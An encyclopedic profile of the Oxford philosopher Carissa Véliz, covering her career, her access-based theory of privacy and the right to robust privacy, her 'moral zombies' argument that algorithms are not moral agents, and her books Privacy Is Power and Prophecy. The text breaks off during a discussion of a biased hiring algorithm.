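# Carissa Véliz: Career and Work of an Oxford Philosopher of Privacy and Digital Ethics

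## Training, the turn to privacy, and posts at Oxford

Carissa Véliz is a philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on privacy and the ethics of artificial intelligence. She is an Associate Professor in the Faculty of Philosophy and its Institute for Ethics in AI, and a Tutorial Fellow at Hertford College, where she teaches undergraduates in small groups. Readers outside philosophy are more likely to know her as the author of *Privacy Is Power* (2020) and *Prophecy* (2026).

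Her field, digital ethics, is the branch of applied ethics that studies the moral questions digital technology raises, including those about data collection and AI. Véliz edited *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, which has chapters on 37 topics; Hertford College's *Professor Carissa Véliz* page mentions the right to internet access, online shaming, predictive policing, price discrimination, medical AI and the risk that AI poses to human survival. These topics have little in common technically, but they raise the same sort of question. In a short profile, the University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Carissa Véliz*, she described the main challenge of AI as working out what we ought to do with it, as opposed to what is technically feasible. For example, an engineer can measure how often a predictive policing program correctly guesses where the next burglary will happen,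 but that measurement cannot settle whether the police may then stop more people on that street.

### Degrees and a start in bioethics

Véliz took a first degree in philosophy at the University of Salamanca in Spain, then a master's at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY), then a doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford. A biographical note by the EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists the degrees in this order but gives no years for them. The doctoral thesis, *On Privacy*, has a 2017 copyright, though the university's archive received its copy only on 3 May 2018. Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher at St Anne's College, and Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher at All Souls College, supervised it. Their fields fit the thesis, which Véliz presents as both ethics and political philosophy. Its chapters range from the definition of privacy to state surveillance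 and computer algorithms.

Véliz's earliest papers on Hertford's list are not about privacy but bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. In *Which Came First, the Chicken or the Egg* (2011), a three-page piece in a neuroscience ethics journal, she objected to the assumption that causes run only from brain to behaviour. Decisions, actions and habits also change the brain's structure, so brain and agency affect each other. This would matter for human enhancement, the attempt to raise people's abilities by drugs or other technical means, which the paper's subtitle mentions. Someone who tries to improve human decisions by looking only at brain mechanisms overlooks how those decisions change the brain.

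Two years later she and David Rodríguez-Arias wrote *The Death Debates* (2013), a reply to James Bernat about how doctors should determine death. Bernat had separated a biological concept of death, which requires that the loss of function be irreversible, from the standard that doctors apply in practice, which requires only that it be permanent. If a patient's heart has stopped and the doctors have agreed not to resuscitate, the loss of circulation is permanent, because circulation will not restart unaided and nobody will try to restart it. The loss may not yet be irreversible, since resuscitation might have worked. The choice of standard determines when the patient counts as dead, and therefore when surgeons may remove organs for donation. The paper's subtitle is a call for public deliberation, so Véliz and Rodríguez-Arias evidently did not regard this as a matter for doctors alone.

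Ten years later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Harvesting* (Véliz and Law 2023), the philosopher Stephen Law asked Véliz what a philosopher adds to debates about AI, and she returned to the example of death. She said people used to treat it as a purely medical question, until bioethicists showed that it is partly a question of value, since we have to decide whether we mean the death of the body, of the person or of consciousness. She also listed things that doctors once did without questioning them, such as withholding a diagnosis, putting patients into trials without telling them, and letting students practise invasive examinations on people under anaesthetic who had not consented. Somebody had to notice that these were moral problems before anybody could fix them, and Véliz thinks philosophers can notice such problems in digital technology too.

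Véliz kept working on her earlier subjects after she turned to privacy. Hertford's list of her publications includes two 2019 papers, one on whether moral enhancement would limit freedom and one on sugar taxes, and a 2022 study, again with Rodríguez-Arias, on which arguments about global poverty motivate people.

### From a family archive to Snowden

Véliz has explained several times how she came to write a thesis on privacy. She told the story in a launch talk for *Privacy Is Power* that the University of Oxford recorded in October 2020, and in *Carissa Véliz*, a podcast interview with Justin Hendrix (2021) for the website Tech Policy Press. She also told it in *We are responsible for creating a culture in which we can remain private*, an undated interview with Proton, the Swiss encrypted-email company, on whose foundation's board she now sits.

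By Véliz's accounts, her grandparents were refugees from the Spanish Civil War who went to Mexico, and the war was a taboo subject in the family. She was writing a dissertation on another topic in ethics (she does not name it in any of the three accounts) when she began looking into the family's history. In archives in Spain she learnt a good deal about who her grandparents had been and what they had done before they left. She found it interesting enough to consider writing about it, and she asked whether she had a right to know what her grandparents had chosen not to tell, and whether she had a right to publish it. A right to know would not settle whether she could publish, since someone can learn a secret innocently and still wrong somebody by publishing it.

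She looked for answers in philosophy but was disappointed. She told Hendrix that there was little on privacy and that most of it was out of date. In the summer of 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed through journalists that intelligence agencies were collecting ordinary people's communications data on a huge scale. Véliz said in the launch talk that this was when a personal concern became a professional one. She gave up the first topic and wrote on privacy instead.

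Véliz gave these accounts from memory, the earliest seven years after the events and at least two while she was promoting a book. They differ in small ways. She mentions her mother going with her to the archives only in the launch talk. She says only in the Proton interview that she went after the relatives had died, which matters for the moral question because by then nobody could ask their permission. The order of events also differs. In the launch talk and the Proton interview, she describes finding the philosophical literature inadequate and then mentions Snowden, whose revelations came "just around the time" or "precisely that summer". In Hendrix's interview, she says the revelations came first and were why she turned to the philosophers.

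The order affects what one thinks caused the change. In the launch-talk version, a family puzzle had already shown her a gap in philosophy, and Snowden made it urgent. In the version she gave Hendrix, mass surveillance made her look. Memory probably can't settle this. The archive may have started the inquiry, but the thesis mostly took up the problem that Snowden had made public. In the abstract, Véliz describes a chapter on security and privacy, where she argues against mass surveillance and for the wide use of encryption, but no chapter on the dead or on what descendants may learn about them. When Proton's interviewer asked whether she had ever decided if she had a right to know, she said she hadn't. She kept putting off the privacy of the dead, and had not yet written the paper she wanted to write about it.

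The claim that philosophers had neglected privacy also needs qualifying, since Véliz devoted a whole chapter of her thesis to the most influential definitions in law and philosophy, and in 2023 she and Steven Cahn published a volume of the more important philosophical papers on the subject. She made a claim that is easier to defend when she told Proton that nobody in philosophy had treated privacy as one of the big topics, on a level with freedom or justice. That complaint is about the subject's standing more than the number of papers, and this lack of standing was an opportunity for a doctoral student.

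### Research fellowships

After her doctorate, Véliz stayed in Oxford as a researcher at two ethics centres, the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The university listed her field there as digital ethics. An author biography from those years, Penguin's *Carissa Véliz*, also lists a fellowship at Christ Church, an Oxford college. She held the research posts until her next appointment in 2020.

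Véliz's work in this period drew on both bioethics and her research on privacy. In 2019 she published a chapter arguing that big data gives a further reason for public universal healthcare, and a short article on what digital ethics can learn from medical ethics. A 2020 paper in the journal *Bioethics* dealt with how much information doctors should collect about their patients. Her other pieces included an article on data privacy in energy systems, written with Philipp Grunewald, and one on free speech online. *Privacy Is Power* came out on 24 September 2020, less than two weeks after Oxford announced her new job, so she must have written it as a research fellow, although the university presented it as one of the first works to come out of her new institute.

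### The Institute for Ethics in AI and Hertford College

Oxford announced the appointment on 11 September 2020, according to the date of a news item linked from the *Professor John Tasioulas* page on OxTalks, the university's events calendar. TORCH's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI* preserves the text of the announcement, which lists Véliz as an Associate Professor in a founding team of seven. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, came from King's College London as director. Milo Phillips-Brown, from MIT, took the other associate professorship. Carina Prunkl and Ted Lechterman joined as postdoctoral fellows, and the other two members were doctoral students. Véliz was also to become a Tutorial Fellow at Hertford. She seems to have taken up both posts by that October, when the chair of her book launch introduced her with both titles.

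The Institute is a research centre in the Philosophy Faculty that brings philosophers and other humanities scholars together with the people who build, use and regulate AI. Stephen A. Schwarzman, the co-founder and chairman of the investment firm Blackstone, funded it as part of a £150 million gift to Oxford in 2019. In *Interview with John Tasioulas the Institute for Ethics in AI* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, Tasioulas said this was the largest single donation to the university since the Renaissance. The gift was mainly for a building to house the Institute and nearly all of Oxford's humanities departments.

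Oxford announced the Institute in June 2019, named its staff in September 2020 and formally launched it on 16 February 2021, during the pandemic, with an online panel that more than 1,300 people watched. On its *Institute for Ethics in AI* page, the University of Oxford argues that AI now needs an effort like the one some forty years ago, when philosophers helped to build medical ethics, a comparison Véliz also likes to draw. In the 2020 announcement, Véliz added the condition that the research be "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech". In 2021 she and three other founding staff, Prunkl, Phillips-Brown and Lechterman, wrote a short piece for the *Journal of Medical Ethics* on black-box algorithms, programs whose reasoning people cannot inspect. The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt has since taken over as interim director for twelve months.

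Having two titles is normal at Oxford because the university and its colleges are separate institutions that share academics. Broadly, the university's faculties run the degree courses, lectures and examinations and train graduate students, while each college admits its own undergraduates and arranges their tutorials, the small-group classes in which students discuss their essays with a tutor. An academic in a joint post works for both. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Hertford College* list gives Véliz's university title, Associate Professor, followed by her college title, Tutorial Fellow in Philosophy. Phillips-Brown has the same arrangement with Jesus College.

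For the college half of her job, Véliz teaches well beyond privacy. She teaches moral philosophy to first-year students of two joint degrees, Philosophy, Politics and Economics (PPE) and Philosophy and Modern Languages (PML), and ethics and philosophy of mind to older undergraduates. She also teaches AI ethics and supervises research. One doctoral student's profile at the Institute for Ethics in AI lists her as supervisor from 2023 to 2026 and includes privacy among the student's specialisms. Véliz told Proton that she had another book in mind, about algorithms, but had too much teaching to write it. Her book *Prophecy*, on prediction from ancient oracles to AI, appeared in 2026.

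Her rank has not changed since 2020. In late November 2026 Hertford College still listed her as Associate Professor, her university title, and Tutorial Fellow, her college title. She is "Professor" on the college's site and "Dr" in the Institute for Ethics in AI's profile, *Dr Carissa Véliz*, but both refer to the same post.

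## The philosophical work: what privacy is and why algorithms are not moral agents

Most of Véliz's philosophy goes back to two questions in her doctoral thesis: what it is to have privacy, and whether a computer program can take it away.

### From the thesis to the book

*On privacy* has seven chapters in three parts. In the first part, on origins, Véliz argues that privacy is a need with deep roots in human evolution, not a recent product of culture. In the second, she denies that privacy belongs only to the private sphere, reviews existing definitions and offers her own, on which having privacy means remaining "personally unaccessed". In the third, on practical conflicts, she argues that mass surveillance is an ineffective and disproportionate response to terrorism, whereas encryption would curb the bulk reading of messages without seriously obstructing criminal investigations. She also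 argues that transparency should sometimes give way to privacy. In the last chapter, she argues that people cannot lose privacy to an algorithm, and that an algorithm that makes decisions cannot violate their right to privacy, because algorithms are neither our peers nor moral agents.

Over the next few years Véliz developed parts of this further in papers, whose abstracts are on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. *In the Privacy of Our Streets* (2018) continues the argument about the private sphere, suggesting that someone who wants a private conversation may do better on a crowded street, where nobody pays much attention, than at home with neighbours who snoop. In *Self-Presentation and Privacy Online* (2022) she argues against philosophers who equate privacy with control over how one appears to others. A politician who is constantly surrounded by cameras, for example, may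 control her image very well and still have hardly any privacy.

Véliz set out the theory in full in *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), part of the Oxford Philosophical Monographs series. In *New book*, a summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI's blog, she explains that the argument about origins now draws on four traits that humans share with some other animals: they withdraw from company, deceive, try to save face and feel uncomfortable when others stare. The book has a chapter on the value of privacy and another on the value of surveillance. But Véliz doesn't think one can simply weigh the two against each other, because surveillance tends to damage the things people want it for, such as security and democracy. The damage is hard to notice and harder to measure. She uses the term "surveillance delusion" for the resulting belief that surveillance has no significant moral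 costs. Algorithms no longer have their own chapter, because Véliz had already written an article about them.

Two philosophers who reviewed the book for a specialist journal called it a remarkable achievement and knew of no better place to start on the subject. They were struck by its scope, since Véliz argues against ten rival accounts of privacy, the oldest from 1890. Kumar (2024), in *Véliz's The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, praised its clarity but found it too focused on Western settings, and wanted more on how gender, caste and class make some people's privacy easier to invade. This complaint has some force because the book presents privacy as a need found in almost all societies, and people who share that need can still differ greatly in how well they can protect their privacy.

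### What it is to have privacy

Philosophers who define privacy mostly hold one of two views. Some say that people have privacy when they control who learns about them, and others say that people have it when nobody has actually gained access. *The Epistemology of Privacy* (Hernández, 2025), a University of Amsterdam master's thesis that largely defends Véliz, illustrates the difference with a case in which Ana tells her friend Ben about a medical diagnosis in a café and a stranger at the next table listens in. On the control view, Ana loses privacy only to the stranger, because she chose to tell Ben. On the access view, she loses it to both, because both now know.

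Véliz calls her own account a hybrid. She uses access to explain what privacy is, and something closer to control to explain the right to it. On her definition, Ana has privacy with respect to another person to the extent that two things hold:

- this person has not learned her personal information;
- this person has not seen, heard or otherwise sensed her personal space.

Véliz uses "personal information" to mean, roughly, information that people have reason not to want widely known, so the number of fingers on someone's hand doesn't normally count.

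In the café, Ana loses privacy to Ben because the first condition no longer holds. Nobody has done anything wrong, as people often give up privacy on purpose, for instance to friends and doctors. The stranger causes the same kind of loss but also wrongs her. The second condition covers other cases. If a flatmate walks in while Ana is undressed, she loses some privacy even if he learns nothing about her that he could not have guessed. Hernández thinks a morally neutral definition like this is useful because it identifies where a person has become vulnerable. Ben could now hurt Ana with what he knows, even if he never does.

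Véliz's definition is less vague than some of its rivals. Helen Nissenbaum, for example, understands privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where context determines what is appropriate. Véliz objects that this is too vague and too deferential to social norms. If everybody gets used to employers reading private messages, it may be hard to explain why the practice is wrong using a theory that bases its standard on custom.

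Her two conditions are sometimes in tension. In the book, Véliz imagines that Kramer sees Elaine naked but is so drunk that he doesn't believe his eyes or thinks he is hallucinating. She is inclined to say that Elaine has lost no privacy, because Kramer has formed no belief about her. The two reviewers found this puzzling. Kramer has plainly sensed Elaine's personal space, which should be enough under the second condition, and Elaine could reasonably complain that he invaded her privacy. Sensory access either reduces privacy by itself or does so only when it produces a belief.

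The least damaging repair is probably to give up the verdict on Kramer, which Véliz states only as a tendency. The second condition is still needed for cases that belief can't explain. A flatmate who has seen Ana undressed before acquires no new belief by looking again, yet he takes something from her each time. Hernández's Amsterdam thesis doesn't settle the matter, because it deals only with information and sets personal space aside.

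Hernández does disagree with Véliz about information. Véliz thinks a true belief can be enough for a loss of privacy even when the believer has no good grounds for it. Suppose a neighbour dreams that Ana is pregnant, believes the dream, and happens to be right. He may gossip or treat her differently, just as he would if he had seen a test result, and Véliz takes this as a reason to count the case as a loss of privacy. Hernández replies that the consequences bear on how badly the neighbour has wronged Ana, but the definition was supposed to be neutral about wrongs. Hernández thinks a loss of privacy requires a proper connection between the fact and the belief, such as evidence or a causal link. This seems right, because otherwise people would lose privacy whenever a stranger made a lucky guess.

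### The right to robust privacy

Suppose Ana leaves her diary at Ben's house and Ben doesn't open it. She has lost no privacy to him. But if he left it shut only because he couldn't be bothered, and would have read it had he been curious or angry with her, then her privacy depended on his mood. Véliz thinks people who demand a right to privacy want robust privacy, which means that others not only leave them alone as things stand but are also disposed to leave them alone if circumstances were different.

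She takes the idea from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who argues that a slave whose master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he pleased. Someone with an unused key to another person's bedroom camera has similar power. According to Hernández, Véliz distinguishes in the book between Ben's failure to respect the right and a violation, which requires that someone invades another's privacy, tries to, or gets into a position to do so with that intention. She calls a justified invasion an infringement, for example when the police read a diary because it contains information that will save a thousand lives.

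The distinction between privacy and the right to privacy is most useful in the case that drew Véliz to the subject, Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance. The US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, defended their bulk collection by saying that nobody ever looked at most of the data. Véliz can accept this, because on her definition, as in the last chapter of her thesis, people lose no privacy if only a program has handled their messages. But the agencies violated the right to privacy by putting themselves in a position to read the messages whenever they wanted. An agency might reply that it intends to read only suspects' messages, but Véliz's wording covers intentions about future and merely possible situations, and an agency that would open anybody's file as soon as it took an interest in them has such an intention.

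Kevin Macnish, who also writes on the ethics of surveillance, thinks the agencies' data collection was wrong because of the risks that stored data create and how the collection makes people feel. Véliz thinks this misses something, because the agencies would have abused people's privacy even if they had made the data perfectly safe.

Philosophers usually say what privacy is and then define the right to privacy as a right to that. Véliz instead holds that privacy and the right to privacy concern different things. Her reviewers were not sure that this was the better method, and wished she had explained whether her right to privacy was what others had been trying to describe. Hernández answers a similar complaint from the philosopher Lauritz Munch with the example of a colleague who keeps asking Ana intrusive questions. If she never answers, he learns nothing and she loses no privacy, yet he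 seems to violate her right to it. A right that only protects her from being accessed can't explain this. A critic could still say that the colleague's behavior is harassment and has nothing to do with privacy, but that seems strained, given what the questions are about.

Munch's other objection is harder to meet. Suppose a neighbour buys an X-ray device to look through Ana's wall but never uses it. On Véliz's account he has already violated her right, but Munch thinks he hasn't. Hernández replies that if the neighbour tried the device and found it broken, he would surely have violated her right. Perhaps he would, but Munch's example involves no attempt, and one can think that a failed attempt violates the right while buying the device doesn't. To defend Véliz here, one has to fully accept her comparison with the slave and his master, so that gaining power over someone already wrongs them.

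Hernández also thinks the account should add misuse of information to its list of violations. In one example, Ana tells Ben her diagnosis, and Ben later sells it to her insurance company. Véliz says that Ben invades Ana's privacy, but Ana consented to his knowing the diagnosis, and it is the insurer who learns it without her consent. Véliz does hold that the right to privacy brings with it a duty of silence, as well as a duty of ignorance, which is the duty not to pry. Hernández thinks it is too weak to say that Ben merely neglected a duty. Véliz could add misuse to the list without giving up anything important.

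### Moral zombies

In her thesis, Véliz had argued that algorithms can't violate rights because they are not moral agents. In *Moral zombies*, published in *AI and Society*, Véliz (2021) leaves privacy aside and argues more generally that algorithms are not moral agents. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity and betrays its friends much as people do, but feels neither pleasure nor guilt. It can do good and harm, but that doesn't make it a moral agent, since hurricanes also do harm. Véliz thinks we can't imagine such a creature as a moral agent. She sees algorithms as partial zombies because they take over some human decisions, such as whom to hire, without feeling anything.

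She doesn't number her premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A being that has never felt pain or pleasure cannot understand what it is to hurt or benefit someone.
2. Nothing matters to a being that feels nothing, so it has no values.
3. A being without values cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A being that cannot act for moral reasons is not accountable for what it does, and so is not a moral agent.
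5. Algorithms feel nothing.

It follows that algorithms are not moral agents.

The first premise does not require anyone to have felt every kind of pain. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because some acquaintance with pain is enough. Véliz describes sentience as an "internal moral lab". When we imagine what an action would do to somebody, we flinch or feel pleased, and that feeling motivates us. The next two premises come from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without some feeling. If a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, Véliz says, the stranger's aching arms are not its reason, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like and doesn't want to relieve them. It offers because it has been instructed to. What we call its values could only be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

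For the fourth premise, she considers eight senses of autonomy distinguished by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and discards most of them. She discards the ability to operate without human help, for example, because tornadoes have it as well as algorithms. The senses that matter are governing oneself and responding to reasons, because they make a being answerable to others. Véliz gives the example of software that finds customers for expensive, nearly worthless American for-profit colleges by looking for poor people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software does not consider whether it should prey on them, and its victims would seek redress from the people who built and used it.

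She admits that she can't prove the fifth premise, but adds that she can't prove that rocks don't feel either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel.

Some of Véliz's supporting evidence is now dated. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that one can only program it. Today's chatbots often change their answers when a user gives them an argument. She also claimed that no machine could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience. Current language models can often pick out the moral problem in a case and give sensible advice about it. If she is right, either these models feel something or doing this "adequately" requires more than that. Véliz would presumably say the latter, since a chatbot can change its answer in response to an argument without caring about it. But then the behaviour of machines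 no longer supports her case much, and the case depends almost entirely on the link between feeling and valuing.

Véliz considers the suggestion that algorithms just aren't intelligent enough yet to be moral agents. She replies that psychopaths can be highly intelligent and still lack remorse and sympathy, and that some philosophers do not regard them as full moral agents. Psychopaths feel pain, so the example also shows that sentience isn't sufficient for moral agency. Véliz accepts this, because she claims only that sentience is necessary.

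### Agency without feeling

A functionalist about morality thinks that being a moral agent is a matter of what a system does, so a machine that responded to moral considerations exactly as a good person does would be a moral agent. Véliz foresaw this objection and had two answers. The first is that programmers can only give a machine stand-ins for morality. They might tell it not to make people cry, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and there would always be another exception they hadn't thought of. The second, which she considers more important, is that people who treat algorithms as responsible will fail to hold the designers and owners responsible.

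*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) makes the functional case in much more detail and quotes Véliz. Semler says a moral agent needs the capacity to act, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and argues that a being could have each of these without any conscious experience. The disagreement is friendly, as Véliz was one of two supervisors of Semler's doctoral thesis (2025) on artificial moral agency, and Semler thanks her in the paper.

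Semler argues that a machine could act on beliefs and desires without feeling anything. People believe that Switzerland is a country without any particular feeling, and many of their desires have no feel either. Semler cites Pettit, from whom Véliz took the idea of robust privacy, for the view that a desire is defined by its role in producing action. So a machine could want a stranger to be well off, believe that helping would achieve this, and help for that reason. Its concept of pain would not include what pain feels like, but it could still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is wrong, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations.

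Véliz's best reply is that Semler's examples all involve people who feel something. A man can understand what a woman faces at work without having been through it, but he has been hurt in other ways. Semler takes this reply seriously and asks why a little experience should make so much difference. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, yet we understand that it is wrong to make one suffer. Anyone who thinks moral agency requires sentience has to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt some pain gives a person a grasp of morality in general.

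Véliz's moral lab offers a partial explanation, but mainly of how human beings come to care about each other. It doesn't rule out that something else could play the same role in another kind of being. Semler has no example of a moral agent without feeling and admits that the claim that one is possible is partly speculative. Many philosophers, including Pettit, hold that companies are moral agents, but Semler points out that companies are made up of people who feel, so they need not count against Véliz's view.

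The remaining disagreement is about valuing. If a machine reliably gives great weight to other people's suffering when it decides what to do, Semler would say that it has the desires morality requires, while Véliz would say that it only has a number on a list. More facts about the machine's behaviour won't settle this. Véliz has the more natural account of blame and punishment, because locking up a robot that doesn't value its freedom would only be for show. Semler concedes that some of our practices would be out of place with such an agent, but thinks it could still deserve praise or blame.

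Véliz's worry about letting people escape responsibility is a good reason to be careful about what we call a moral agent, but it gives little reason to think that no machine could be one. Employers are liable for harm their employees do at work, even though the employees are moral agents. A company could likewise remain liable for a machine that was a moral agent. Semler does not count simple chatbots as moral agents, and expects that real artificial ones would be difficult to build.

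### Emojis

In 2023 Véliz drew a practical conclusion in *Chatbots Shouldn't Use Emojis*, a one-page article in *Nature*. In the abstract on PhilPeople, she calls for limits on AI's ability to simulate human feelings, starting with a ban on emotive language. She argues that emojis are especially manipulative because people respond instinctively to anything that looks like a face, even a crude cartoon. A user who sees a smiling face after a chatbot's reply may react as if somebody were pleased, though on her view nobody is. This point doesn't depend on whether algorithms can be moral agents, since the moral agent Semler imagines wouldn't be pleased either.

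## Two books for general readers: Privacy Is Power and Prophecy

Véliz first meant to write an academic book from her privacy research. She told Hendrix that she changed her mind because companies and governments had an interest in keeping people badly informed about surveillance, and because the moment seemed too important for an academic book alone. She wrote the book she would have liked to read when she first began to worry. *Privacy Is Power* opens by following a person through a day and describing what companies and governments learn about them, because Véliz thinks "data" sounds too abstract to alarm anyone.

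### How the data economy grew

In Véliz's account, Google began with an excellent search engine and no way to pay for it. The company knew that advertising could compromise its loyalty to users, but it found that personal data let it target advertisements far more precisely than its competitors could, which made it very rich. The US Federal Trade Commission saw a danger and recommended that Congress regulate the use of data, with rules similar to those the European Union later adopted in its data protection law, the GDPR.

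After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government shelved those plans. Intelligence agencies realised they could copy the data companies had collected, a practice Snowden later exposed. Véliz thinks the agencies meant well but chose the wrong tool. Big data is good at predicting what people will buy because billions of people buy things every day, whereas terrorism is rare. Suppose a country of 60 million people contains 100 terrorists, and a program classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It will flag 99 of the terrorists, along with about 600,000 innocent people.

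By then technology companies depended on personal data, which gave them a reason to persuade people that privacy was obsolete. In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that norms about privacy had evolved. Véliz likes to point out that he protected his own privacy by buying the four houses around his home.

The weak point in this history is the role of 9/11, since nobody knows whether Congress would have followed the Commission's advice without the attacks. Véliz complained to Hendrix in 2021 that the United States still had no federal privacy law. Panic over the attacks is unlikely to have lasted twenty years, so something else was probably in the way too, perhaps the companies' lobbying.

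### Data as power

Véliz thinks personal data is valuable mainly because it gives whoever holds it power over others, though people usually explain its value by saying that companies can sell it. She borrows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that power, like energy, changes from one form into another. Money can buy political influence, and political influence can bring military power. Data allows a company to predict and influence what people will do. In the launch talk, which the University of Oxford recorded, Véliz said that Google and Facebook technically sell advertisers access to people and the chance to influence them, rather than the data itself. The money from this then pays for lobbying.

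Véliz concludes that good regulation blocks such conversions, so that a rich company can't buy votes or politicians. She also uses the idea to explain why regulators were slow to act. They suspected a monopoly when a company could raise its prices without losing customers. This test didn't work for companies that charged nothing, even though they could impose worse and worse conditions on their users.

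She also rejects the view that privacy is a personal preference. Someone who uploads their genetic data also exposes their parents, siblings, children and distant relatives, any of whom might lose insurance or face deportation. Location data exposes neighbours and colleagues. Véliz therefore doubts that individuals have the moral authority to give up their privacy. This conclusion is far-reaching, since almost anything people reveal about their own lives, in a memoir for example, also reveals something about someone else's. The argument supports limits on what companies may collect better than it supports a duty on individuals to keep quiet.

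Véliz adopts security technologist Bruce Schneier's suggestion that personal data is a toxic asset, and compares it to asbestos. Asbestos is cheap to mine and protects buildings from fire, so builders put it in walls and plumbing before people understood that it causes cancer. Personal data is also cheap to collect and useful, but it leaves people open to discrimination, extortion and public humiliation. Véliz thinks it also harms society, because companies that know whether someone is rich or poor, or a man or a woman, stop treating people as equals. She accepts that the comparison has a limit, since doctors cannot do without personal data. She would let people go on using it but would change the terms of its use.

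### Ending the trade in personal data

Her main remedy is to ban the buying and selling of personal data. Even very capitalist societies keep some things off the market, she says, such as votes, human organs and the results of sports matches. She would also ban personalised content, including advertising, because political campaigns use it to manipulate voters. Anybody who still held personal data would owe fiduciary duties to the people it describes. A surgeon who wants to practise a technique may operate only if the operation is good for the patient, and a company with a clever idea for using people's data could likewise go ahead only if it used the data in their interest.

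Fiduciary duties would not work well alone. Directors already owe duties to their company, and if it makes its money from targeted advertising, those duties would conflict with the ones they owed to users. Véliz says the most important thing to ask about a company is how it makes its money. Banning the trade in personal data would remove the conflict, so the two remedies belong together.

She also wants companies to delete data routinely. This is hard because someone has to know where all the copies are. One solution is to tag data so that its owner can follow it, but Véliz concedes that a tag also ties the data more firmly to a person. She asks readers to do what they can, for example by using Signal instead of WhatsApp. She doesn't expect them to succeed in protecting themselves, but she thinks politicians and companies will notice if 5 or 10 per cent of people make an effort. Each request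 to delete data also leaves a record that regulators can later use as evidence that customers did not consent.

### Nielsen's questions

Rasmus Nielsen, who studies political communication and chaired the launch, asked how strong the evidence was that data collection causes harm. He asked whether the case against it was like the case against tobacco, which a large body of research supports, or more like the debate about genetically modified food, where the evidence is less settled and people argue for precaution.

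Véliz answered that the harm was a demonstrated fact, though causes in politics are always more open to dispute than causes in biology. She cited the Second World War, when the Nazis killed about 75 per cent of Jews in the Netherlands, which had kept detailed population records that included religion and ancestry, and about 25 per cent in France, which had chosen not to collect such information. A French army official, René Carmille, offered to run a new census for the occupiers and then rigged the punch-card machines so they never recorded answers about Jewish ancestry.

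The example doesn't quite answer Nielsen. France and the Netherlands also differed in how the Germans governed them and in how easily people could hide or cross a border, so the records can explain only part of the gap. These were also state registers, whereas Véliz mainly criticizes advertising. The comparison does show that stored data can become lethal when a government changes, which is an argument for precaution. That may be enough for her case, since people reasonably take precautions against much less likely disasters.

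Nielsen also admitted that he had hardly changed his own habits after Snowden's revelations. He suggested that some people may understand the bargain and prefer convenience. Véliz replied that nobody was offered a bargain, because companies explained it only after people already depended on their services. She also thinks that people give up little convenience by protecting their privacy, since Signal works as well as its rivals. Her argument is convincing for messaging, but less so for services that people like because they are personalised.

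His last worry was that Véliz relies on the state to regulate companies when the state also benefits from surveillance. She agreed that companies and governments had worked together from the start, but thought governments were beginning to see insecure data as a threat to national security. Foreign agents could, for example, use data from a dating app to blackmail officials. That gives a government a reason to keep data from foreigners, but not from its own police. Véliz's better answer is that voters can push some parts of a democratic government to act against others.

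### From surveillance to prediction

Véliz told Hendrix in 2021 that her next work would be "more about power than privacy", and about algorithms that decide who gets a loan, a job or a flat. That work became *Prophecy*, which Doubleday published in the United States on 21 April 2026 and Swift Press published in Britain on 7 May, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*. It is linked to *Privacy Is Power* because companies collect data largely to predict people. Véliz thinks they would have much less reason to watch people if they stopped predicting them. The University of Texas's ethics programme notes in a review for Ethics Unwrapped that she lets readers skip the first two chapters, which cover the history of divination and of probability, before she turns to AI in the third.

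Véliz starts from the claim that a prediction is never a fact, because facts concern the past and the present, and the future does not exist yet. Her example in *Beware the AI Prophets*, an October 2026 podcast episode from The Maybe, is the sentence "It's going to rain in a couple of hours." It sounds like a description but is at best an educated guess, and the speaker may be using it to tell a friend not to go for a walk. She therefore calls a prediction a command disguised as a description. On the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 657*, she added that people who treat a prediction as a fact are obeying in advance, a phrase she takes from the historian Timothy Snyder.

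"Command" is too strong a word for a friend's forecast of rain, but it fits better when the forecaster wants something and has power over the listener. One of Véliz's examples in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* is the astrologer of King Louis XI of France. The king planned to have him thrown out of a window, but first asked him how long he expected to live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and this forecast persuaded the king to let him live, regardless of whether it was true.

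Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about people can also change what happens. Suppose a bank's program predicts that Ana won't repay a business loan, and the bank turns her down. She borrows elsewhere at a much higher rate and defaults because she can't keep up the payments. The forecast has come true partly because the bank acted on it. If she gives up on the business instead, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid, and the bank's records contain no mistake. In *Are We Too Obsessed With AI Predictions?*, an episode of the Big Technology Podcast, Véliz makes a similar complaint: "It creates no error signals." Ana also can't easily object. If the bank had a rule about income, she could show that it had got her income wrong. But Véliz argues in an essay for The Economist (2026) that people cannot contest a decision when a program has matched patterns and nobody can state the criteria.

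Hiring works the same way. Véliz and Law discuss an Amazon hiring program trained on data from ten years in which the company had mostly hired men. The program marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, a women's football team. If Amazon had kept using such a program, the next ten years of data would have looked much like the last.

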